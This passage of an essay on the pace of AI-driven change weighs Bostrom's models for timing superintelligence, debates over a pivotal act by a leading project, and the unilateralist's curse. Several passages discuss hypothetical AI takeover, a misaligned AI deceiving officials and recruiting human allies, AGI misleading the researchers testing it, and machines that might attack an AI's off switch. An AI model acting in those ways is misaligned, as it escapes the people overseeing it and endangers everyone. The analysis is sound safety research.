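Lee thinks the number will stay high because the last human tasks are scattered around the world, such as being on site at a particular mine in Chile or crawling under a building to connect a cable. But he accepts that AI could run a whole society through willing workers wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. Needing people would give an AI a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them make decisions.

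Robots could shorten this period considerably. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined countries converting car factories to make robots, much as they switched to making weapons in wartime. Binder expects robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years of AGI. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people. The comparison is rough, since a robot in a car factory can't repair a cable in Chile. But it suggests that AI might depend on people for only a few years after full automation, even without exotic new technology.

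People would not necessarily be safe during those few years. A misaligned AI could mistakenly believe it was self-sufficient, and a person could use AI to commit mass murder without caring what happened to the machines. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to take precautions, because it could control the world while still relying on people for repairs.

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, she describes a later stage, when people would only get in the way of running the chip factories, mines and power stations that AI depends on. She expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by then, and thinks AI systems could easily take over. People would be unable to resist, so their survival would depend on whether the AI systems were aligned.

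### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Full automation could be dangerous even if AI always followed instructions. Governments have needed people to pay taxes and fight wars, and Binder argues that this need has helped make rulers accountable to their people. Rulers who get their money from oil can often ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could let every government do the same. He compares citizens to horses, which farmers and armies stopped keeping once engines could do their work.

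Soldiers also matter because they can refuse orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building and the crowd around it. Machines would obey whoever controlled them, unless someone had designed them to refuse illegal orders.

Oil wealth doesn't always produce a dictatorship. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests people have a better chance of keeping their rights if strong institutions are in place before machines make their labor unnecessary. The speed of automation therefore matters a great deal. If it took 40 years, workers could use strikes and elections to win a share of the machines' output while employers still needed them, but if it took five, they might lose their bargaining power before the next election.

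Slow change has its own danger, because people may not notice what they are losing. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI would gradually corrode liberal democracy even if it worked as intended and made people better off in the near term. In his view, AI would only have to strengthen existing trends, especially the concentration of capital, and the result could be irreversible.

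This threatens freedom more directly than survival. Binder stresses that none of it is inevitable, since the machines that build drones can also build houses and hospitals. But people who owned nothing and whose work nobody needed would depend on whoever controlled the machines for food. If those in control turned against them, they would have very little protection.

### Why weak links can speed up harm

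The decades view expects a few slow tasks to hold back the whole economy. Jones warns that these weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. If production can't do without a task, anyone who disrupts that task can do a lot of damage.

Under the same formula, free software brings small gains but broken software causes large losses. In the earlier example of a journey, with σ = 1/2, making a leg that takes up 2% of the travel time ten times slower adds 18% to the total time and cuts the average speed by 15%. The table applies the same calculation to an economy that spends 2% of its income on software.

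| Change in the supply of software | Effect on total output |
|---|---|
| Becomes unlimited | Rises 2% |
| Falls by 90% | Falls 15% |
| Falls by 99% | Falls 66% |

With σ = 0.3, losing 90% of the software would cut output by about half. The calculation overstates the damage from a short failure, because firms have backups and can sometimes return to pen and paper. It also leaves out the deaths that could result if hospitals or water systems failed.

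Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. Such a system might add little to economic growth, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or hack into a virology laboratory. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust an AI, but slow adoption of this kind offers little protection against attackers, who need only one copy and don't care if it makes mistakes.

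Attackers are vulnerable too, because a complicated plot can fail at any essential step, and many of those steps require equipment, materials or accomplices that AI can't supply. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. This works best for devices that can be updated quickly, such as phones, and worst for old equipment that runs for decades without an update.

Human extinction would also take much more than the collapse of an important service. Most attacks of the kind Jones describes would be disasters that people could recover from. Such attacks could still make a takeover or a war more likely by weakening governments when they most needed to act.

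### When faster change could be safer

Fast progress could reduce the total risk of catastrophe by shortening the time people are exposed to it. Suppose the risk is 2% a year until someone develops good defences. If that takes 30 years, the total risk is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30), compared with about 6% if it takes three years.

This assumes that going faster doesn't make each year more dangerous. If the annual risk rose above about 18%, three years would carry more total risk than thirty years at the old rate. That could easily happen if most of the danger came from untested technology, because people would face ten times as many new inventions each year, with no more time to study each one. Speed helps more against dangers that grow with the number of years that pass, such as the chance of an accidental nuclear war.

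Faster progress could also bring better vaccines, more secure software and better alignment methods. Whether these made people safer would depend on whether they arrived before the threats they protect against. If AI sped up all research equally, threats and defences would arrive in the same order as before. But if experiments stay slow, as Amodei expects, an attack that needs only software could arrive years before a defence that needs a clinical trial.

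Slower progress alone wouldn't solve the problem of control. Field reports that Hinton, a neural network pioneer, compared people supervising superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. If nobody learned how to align such a system, taking 30 years to build it would only postpone the takeover. Companies and governments might also hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take any of them back.

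More time is therefore most valuable if people use it to learn how to control AI and to build defences. The table shows how much each mechanism matters under each of the three main views about the speed of change.

| Mechanism | Months | Years | Decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct mistakes | A three-year delay could cover centuries of new technology | A three-year delay covers about 30 years of change | Institutions can mostly keep up, if they act |
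| Leads over rivals | A few months could be decisive | Two years could mean four times the production once industry is automated | Two years are worth a few per cent |
| Takeover before new industry | Could happen with little warning | A serious danger, because software improves faster than factories | Still possible, since a slow economy doesn't rule out fast progress in AI |
| AI's need for people | Could end quickly if AI invents a replacement for human labour | Probably lasts until there are tens of millions of robots | Probably lasts for decades |
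| Citizens' hold on governments | Could disappear before laws change | Could disappear within a few elections | Could wear away unnoticed, but people have time to protect it |
| Harm through weak links | Attacks could come before any defence is ready | Digital attacks could come before physical defences | Attackers could use AI that most defenders have not yet adopted |

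## Should superintelligence be hurried because people are dying?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure both, each year of delay would mean most of those deaths were preventable, and this has to be weighed against the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom (2026) tries to do so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die later, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die before finding one.

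He concludes that people now alive would often gain on average even from a launch with a high risk of killing everyone. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to particular people, in this case those alive now. On this view, human extinction would be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the loss of future generations would not make it worse. An impersonal view also counts people who might live later. There could be so many of them that even a small risk of extinction would outweigh all the lives an early launch might save.

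Much of Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view, and he doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one part of a fuller ethical view and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds would have moral status.

Bostrom's models also assume that a launch either succeeds or kills everyone. They leave out futures in which people survive in misery under an AI or whoever controls it. He suggests that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than his figures imply, because such an AI might not kill everyone. His reasoning holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

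### The break-even risk

The simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. As an illustration, suppose people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,000 after a safe transition. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises the average remaining lifespan when

(1 − p) × 1,000 > 40,

that is, when *p* is below 96%.

Bostrom's own figure is 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. With that figure, the break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because it couldn't stop ageing, the break-even risk would be 33%.

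Bostrom told one reader that the 97% figure means only that average lifespan would rise at any risk below it, not that such a risk is acceptable. At a risk of 96%, the average would still rise, but everyone in the illustration would have a 96% chance of dying now and a 4% chance of a very long life. Bostrom notes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The calculation also ignores the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

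### When waiting pays

In his next model, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger proportion than the share of people who die in the meantime.

Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it to 45% and raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. That is a relative gain of 10%, which on this way of counting is well worth the deaths of 2.5% of people. If the risk is 15%, waiting a year raises the chance of success only from 85% to 86.5%. That relative gain of 1.8% is less than the 2.5% of people who would die, so it is better to launch.

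The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where *m₀* is the death rate before launch (1/40), *m₁* is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a tenth a year). The starting risk affects only how long it takes to get there. The table gives Bostrom's waiting times, with the risk at launch calculated from his formula.

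| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting hardly reduces the risk while people continue to die.

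But the model greatly exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone, whatever their age, the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the near future. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate the model assumes.

The correction makes a large difference when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the death rate rises from 0.75% to nearly 0.9% over a decade, as the people now alive grow older, the best wait is about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 7% instead of 19%. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but the uncorrected assumption consistently favours haste.

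### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. Many people care less about benefits that are further off, so he discounts future benefits by 3% a year. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. An extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. The table adds these assumptions one at a time.

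| Assumptions | Wait if risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year | 50%, falling 10% a year | 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years also worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

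Discounting favours delay because it gives less weight to the distant centuries of life that success would bring. A better life after launch favours haste because waiting means living longer under present conditions. Once the improvement is large enough, increasing it further hardly changes the answer, which then depends mainly on people's chance of living to enjoy it. The last column shows how unstable the results are when safety research is slow.

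Some people have more reason to hurry than others. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and people with hard lives have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore justify an earlier launch. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but they still have fewer years left on average.

If people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years, the best wait would be much longer, since the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects that premise because much of what makes old age unattractive is illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might relieve. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that many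 old people value their remaining time, even when they are ill.

The argument from the worst off also assumes that the cures would reach them. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, which would raise the average lifespan of everyone now alive by about four hours. This is an extreme case, but Bostrom's calculation assumes that everyone gets the full benefit.

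### Build quickly, then pause

So far, Bostrom has assumed in his model that a developer could launch superintelligence today. He next separates the time it takes to build AGI from any pause before its full deployment. Safety researchers have to study weaker systems until AGI exists, but then they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their research.

He therefore assumes that progress on safety is fastest just after AGI arrives. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first three and a half months, by 25% over the next year, by 5 or 10% a year for five years after that, and then by 2% a year. Over the first 16 months, the risk would fall by almost half (0.3^0.3 × 0.75 = 0.52).

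Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is now 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. With the discounting and other adjustments above, the best pause is about nine months. If the developer could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On his figures, the launch would come about four and a half years earlier, and the risk at launch would rise only from 9.4% to 10.5%.

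The advice depends on that burst of progress, and nobody has measured how large it would be. Researchers would probably learn more from AGI than from its predecessors. But they would be studying it when it was most able to mislead them, and today's AI systems can already sometimes detect that they are being tested.

A developer would also need enough time to pause. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead, so if it paused for 16 months, its rivals would overtake it unless they paused too. Clark, in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, suggests critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, because a pause would do harm if it came too early and might be useless if it came too late.

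Bostrom partly answers this with another model, which replaces a fixed launch date with a rule. The developer doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work proceeds, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. In one version with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The gain is modest because he assumes crude tests, and there would be no gain if the people in charge ignored the results.

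### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could leave people less safe than no pause:

- If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- Developers may move to countries with weaker rules or work in secret.
- An exemption for national security could shift the most advanced work to the military, with less public oversight.
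- Countries that sign a treaty may cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and people have had no practice with the systems in between.
- Governments may build an oppressive system of surveillance to enforce the pause, or never lift it.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to spend its lead on safety work. This approach needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but would bring more of the dangers above. A strict international ban could prevent secret and military projects, but he thinks it would be the most likely option to become permanent. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he suggests, both sides might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the main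 data centres were idle.

The list is a good guide to what a pause should avoid, but it is weaker as an argument against pausing because Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are. One reader objected that several of them describe a pause that doesn't work, and so give no reason to reject one that would. Some of the dangers also apply to the late pause that Bostrom prefers. For example, governments would have even more reason to cheat once AGI existed and they could see what it was worth.

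### If the cures take 30 years

All these models assume that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence launches, which is plausible only if it transforms medicine very quickly. Suppose instead that the risk still comes at launch, but the cures take another 30 years to reach people, who go on dying at the present rate in the meantime. In the illustration with 1,000 years of life, the average after a safe launch becomes

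40 × (1 − e^(−30/40)) + 1,000 × e^(−30/40) ≈ 493 years.

The first term is the years people live during the 30-year period, and the second is the long life of those who survive it. The break-even risk falls to 92% (1 − 40/493). The table also gives the result with future years discounted at 3%.

| When the cures arrive | Share of people who die first | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with a 3% discount |
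|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | None | 96% | 44% |
| 10 years later | 22% | 95% | 31% |
| 30 years later | 53% | 92% | 13% |

Without discounting, the lag hardly matters, because even a 50% chance of living 1,000 years is worth far more than 40 years. With discounting, the lag removes most of the case for taking a large risk and makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. With a 3% discount rate, the lag increases the best wait from just under three years to about 14 years. Without discounting, the increase is only from nine months to 14 months.

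The lag also changes who gains from haste. If cures took 30 years, launching a year earlier would save people who would otherwise die about 30 years from now. It would do nothing for people dying today and very little for anyone now over 70. The table overstates the share of people who would die during the lag, because the model has too many deaths. Even so, most people who are now old or seriously ill would die before the cures arrived, and their plight is what makes the argument for haste so powerful. Most children would live to see the cures even if the launch came several years later.

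Bostrom accepts that trials and distribution would delay the benefits of treatments developed just before superintelligence, but he has to assume that superintelligence would remove those delays. If Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years for most major diseases is right, the lag would be short enough that much of Bostrom's argument would still hold. If it would take decades, his argument would be much weaker.

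### Caring about the future

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected to leaving out future generations. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not caring whether there are any.

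Habryka has the stronger argument, because even a little concern for the future changes the answer. Another reader rebuilt Bostrom's waiting model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait rises from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, but the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The longer wait would not lower the risk if safety research made no progress.

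Jan Kulveit made a related objection that doesn't require counting people who don't yet exist. Many people alive now want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and a calculation based on years of life leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replies that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. He says the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction.

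The reply about relatives is reasonable, but the other is not enough. If living people want humanity to continue, an account of their interests should include the harm extinction would do to that wish. How much they care is less clear. One commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked about extinction in the simplest terms didn't think it uniquely bad. This is reason to doubt that most people would sacrifice everything for the distant future, but they might still sacrifice a tenth of a very long life.

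### Could ordinary medicine do it instead?

Bostrom agrees that the case for haste would be weaker if people could live much longer without superintelligence. For example, if scientists were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. He also tests a case in which death rates fall to their lowest level as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it fully. In that case, with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate.

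But Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. A reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but barely examines the alternative that could change his conclusion the most. Bostrom replied that ageing research has progressed slowly so far, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts that possibility as another reason to pause as late as possible. He also thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods of freezing people after death preserve them well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone signs up, and he sees formidable social obstacles.

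The reader is right to object that the main results assume people would keep dying at today's rate without superintelligence, even if AI became very good at biology. Nobody knows whether AI that was safe enough to deploy could slow ageing, but if it could, it could give old people some of the extra years Bostrom argues superintelligence could bring, without risking everyone else's lives.

### Nobody agreed to the operation

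A surgical patient can refuse an operation, but the gamble on superintelligence would involve everyone on Earth, and Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He made the case for informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*.

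Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that a doctor can work out the risks of an operation and leave the decision to the patient, and that his analysis of AI timing could likewise inform whoever makes that choice. He expects the actual decision process to fall short of the ideal in any case. His answer is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it gives no company or government the right to act on the result.

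There is a moral difference between killing people and failing to save them, though someone in favour of haste could reply that nobody consented to a delay either, and that people who die waiting also lose everything. Another reader illustrated the difference by noting that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model measures only average lifespan, and that deliberately killing a random group may be worse than allowing technology to advance. If that distinction matters, a full comparison can't treat deaths from a failed launch and deaths from disease as the same kind of loss. Even a majority vote would expose many people to a risk they had refused, along with children too young to be asked.

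## Should the first capable project take one decisive action?

Bostrom advises a leading developer to pause and make its AI safer, but it can do so only until its rivals catch up. In Yudkowsky's alternative, the first project with a powerful enough AI could use its short lead to perform a pivotal act, a single large action meant to end the period in which AI could destroy humanity. In most versions, the project uses its AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

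Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty instead. The idea still matters because a company that thought it was ahead of reckless rivals could independently reach the same conclusion.

### What counts as pivotal

The Arbital page *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky, who used the site to explain his terms, made the definition strict because he expected people to stretch it to cover whatever they were already working on. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market would count, because companies would go on building AI as before.

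Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Red aces are superintelligences that turn out well, black aces are ones that turn out disastrously, and the dealing stops at the first ace. If 10% of the aces are red, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, however slowly the cards are dealt. A pivotal act would be like raising the share of red aces to 90%. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but Arbital wouldn't call it pivotal.

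Delaying AGI by a few years therefore doesn't count as a pivotal act, though *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that people often use the term that way. A commenter there added that a delay can count if someone has a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay would count if researchers had a method that would make AI safe after six years' work.

A pivotal act can be peaceful. In one example that defenders like to give, an AI invents a way to scan human brains and run them as computer simulations. Arbital describes a scenario in which fifty researchers run 10,000 times faster than normal. Each would live through about 190 years in a week, or 5,000 years in a six-month lead, which they could spend working on alignment. They might still fail, but they would have time to check their work.

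Simulating human brains would harm nobody directly, but it would be difficult for the AI. Nobody can do it yet, and the AI would have to make it possible before a rival finished its own system. Arbital also warns that someone could cause a catastrophe by using a detailed brain scan to work out how to build a misaligned AI.

### The argument, and where it depends on speed

Yudkowsky made the case for one decisive action in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay. He expected that two years after the leading project gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. If the leader built only weak, safe systems, one of the others would build a dangerous one. A weak AI couldn't stop them, because if stopping them were that easy, people could already do it. The leader would therefore have to build an AI powerful enough to be dangerous and align it well enough to carry out that one limited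 task.

To show how much power this would take, he gave the example of destroying all the world's AI chips. He said that he didn't advocate it, and that it wouldn't be enough if factories could make more chips. He also wrote that he would accept an AI that did some pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That shows how desperate he thought the situation was, and why other people might not want a project that shared his views to decide for them.

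The table shows which parts of the argument depend on a rapid transformation.

| Premise | Does it need rapid change? |
|---|---|
| A misaligned AI could kill everyone | No |
| Rivals will be able to build one within months or a few years | Partly: AI has to improve quickly, but the economy doesn't |
| Persuasion and law are too slow | Yes: if rivals needed decades, governments would have time to act |
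| Only a dangerously powerful AI could stop the others | No |
| The leader can align its AI for one limited task | No, but rapid progress leaves less time to learn how |
| The AI can finish the task before rivals catch up | Yes, especially if the task needs new machines |
| No government will stop the project first | Yes: a project that takes years is hard to hide |

Finishing in time is the hardest of these. On the months view, a six-month lead could equal decades of invention. If AI made a century of progress in a decade, the same lead would equal only five years of ordinary progress, which is unlikely to be enough for brain simulation. So on the years view, the pivotal act, like laws, might come too late.

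### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticized the argument in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that somebody would probably build an unsafe AGI if the world let other projects continue after the first built a safe one. But he denied that the first project should therefore shut the others down by force, and he counted sabotage and threats as force even if nobody got hurt. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought the first project should do this.

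He mainly argues that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Employees change jobs and talk, so rivals would learn that the company was willing to destroy their data or equipment. Those rivals would fear for their safety and have more reason to reach AGI first, even if that meant taking more risks. Other institutions would also be less willing to work with the company.

The plan would also damage the project from within. The company would have to hire people comfortable treating everyone else as an enemy. As the company grew and its employees knew one another less well, a new employee with ordinary doubts could look like a traitor. Critch later added that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such employees might one day use the AI against the company for what they saw as the greater good.

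If the project built a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. They might then act without knowing whether the AI was deceiving them.

Critch offers no measurements to support these predictions. Some defenders reasonably doubt that the intention would add much to a race that already has many causes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a warning from Alex Zhao, a scientist at OpenAI, that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Governments could have that fear even if nobody were planning a pivotal act. Still, a company that expects its rival to destroy its computers has more reason to take desperate risks than one that expects to lose customers. Critch is probably right that the plan would make the race worse, though nobody can say by how much.

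Other defenders suggest a compromise in which no company sets out to perform a pivotal act, but a well-meaning company performs one if it finds itself able to. Rivals would find it hard to tell this policy from one of aiming for a pivotal act from the start, since under both they would expect the leader to shut them down.

### Spreading the work over many institutions

Critch wants humanity to be able to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from 2022, he proposes a "pivotal process" in which many people and institutions each make part of the change.

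His example is a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that could physically shut down computers running rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and different states might install them in their own territory. Before AGI exists, AI companies could build support for such measures by demonstrating new AI abilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less scary only because it was vague. Someone would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. He said he had chosen the example of destroying chips to be frank about how frightening any effective measure would be. Another reader pointed out that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it.

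Yudkowsky is right that dividing the work wouldn't make the finished system gentle, but it would affect who controlled it. If several governments had to approve each part, courts and voters would have chances to object, which they would never have if a company ran the project in secret.

Defenders also doubted that governments would cooperate. They pointed out in 2022 that governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Banning it should have been easier than stopping dangerous AI work, they argued, because everyone understands plagues and there is far less money in making them. A year later, one person who had made this argument conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work and that he deserved to lose some credit for his prediction.

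One critic also objected that Critch listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing its chance of success with that of a joint effort. The objection is fair, but the critic asserted without argument that acting alone was at least a hundred times as likely to work.

Christiano took Critch's side in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), even though he expected AI to transform the world within years and saw a real chance that it would take only months. He argued that many smaller uses of AI could reduce the danger by helping with alignment research, showing people convincingly what a misaligned system might do, and taking up opportunities that such a system would otherwise use to grow.

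Christiano also doubted that the act could stay limited. An AI strong enough to restrict the world's computers against governments' wishes would give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, which they could use to impose anything else they wanted. Governments would rightly see that as a threat to their existence. He thought only someone extremely confident that ordinary politics would fail could prefer this route.

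A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. Five independent safeguards that each stopped half of all accidents would together stop 97% of them. A defender of pivotal acts answered that AGI is a new kind of event, so rules about complex systems may not apply. The safeguards also may not be independent, because one superintelligence might get past all five by the same method. Layers are more likely to work if people put them in place while AI is still fairly weak, and Christiano's own recent forecasts suggest that little time may be left to do so.

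### Building takes time, and governments may notice

A pivotal act that needed new machines would have to wait for people to build and test them. An engineer discussing Critch's essay estimated that finding a solution had been less than 1% of the work on systems they had helped build. The project would have to design a factory, get permits and order thousands of parts, which took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s.

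Software can act faster, but it may not do enough. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked one well-understood target and probably destroyed only about a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to stop every rival and keep them from rebuilding.

A government would have plenty of chances to notice a large secret factory and seize the project. Hashim writes in *Government control of AI has begun* that the White House has already started deciding for itself who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities. This shows that officials will step in over an AI they know about, but it is weaker evidence that they would discover a hidden one. Secrecy would be difficult, though, if AI companies' systems are as easy to break into as Christiano says.

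Yudkowsky would answer that a superintelligence could get its machines right with very few tests. Even then, people would need time to check the plan. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), which defends much of Yudkowsky's essay, says that people might need months or years to understand machines that an AI had designed to destroy chips. They would have to be sure, for example, that the machines wouldn't also attack people or the AI's own off switch. Christiano argued in 2022 that checking a design is usually much easier than inventing it. That is true of a mathematical proof, but it is less reassuring for an untested machine that the project may get only one chance to use.

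The same delays would slow down a hostile AI that needed new machines. But a hostile AI might gain power without them by deceiving officials and recruiting human allies. The time needed to build things is therefore a stronger reason to doubt pivotal acts than to doubt the danger they are meant to prevent.

### The unilateralist's curse

One defender argued that a team could handle its doubts with an ordinary comparison of risks, weighing the chance that its own AI was misaligned against the chance that someone else would build a misaligned one while the team waited. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in this comparison.

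Even if no team is biased, there is reason to expect a bad result. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider cases in which any one of several people could take an action alone. The person who thinks most highly of the action is the most likely to take it, and also the most likely to have overestimated its value. In 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

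Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five actors each independently have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty actors it is 88%. To keep the total risk for five actors to 10%, each actor's chance of error would have to be about 2%.

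The unilateralist's curse applies when any one actor can go ahead without the others and each relies on its own judgement. The argument for a pivotal act assumes much the same situation, in which several projects become able to act within a couple of years of one another. They don't have to decide at the same time, because if four careful projects decline, the fifth can still go ahead.

The 41% figure assumes that the projects make independent mistakes. Companies that read the same research and hire from the same small group of people will often make the same mistakes, and if they always agreed, the risk would be only 10%. The calculation also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A company that stood to gain enormous power from a pivotal act would have another reason to overrate it.

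Defenders can apply the same arithmetic to launching a dangerous AGI, which any one company can also do alone. If five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly believing that theirs is safe, the chance of a disastrous launch is again 41%. Joint action has a similar weakness when it needs everyone's consent. If five governments must all sign a good agreement and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A pivotal process would therefore be more likely to succeed if it could go ahead without every country's consent.

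Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy:

- **Share evidence and reasoning before deciding.** This may resolve the disagreement, but it is difficult when the information is itself dangerous.
- **Demand stronger evidence.** Each actor should ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of their model, an actor on its own should act whenever it expects any benefit. If there are four, each should hold back unless the benefit it expects is larger than the typical error in its estimate.
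- **Defer to the group, even while disagreeing with it.** Actors can follow existing laws or hold a vote. If no vote is possible, each can act only if it thinks a majority of those able to act would agree.

Voting works very well in the simple example. A harmful act would win a majority only if at least three of the five were wrong, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

The hard part is deciding who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act would leave out people who could have developed that ability but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. This would be a serious flaw in a vote among leading AI companies, because people who thought nobody should build superintelligence would mostly not be running one. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect.

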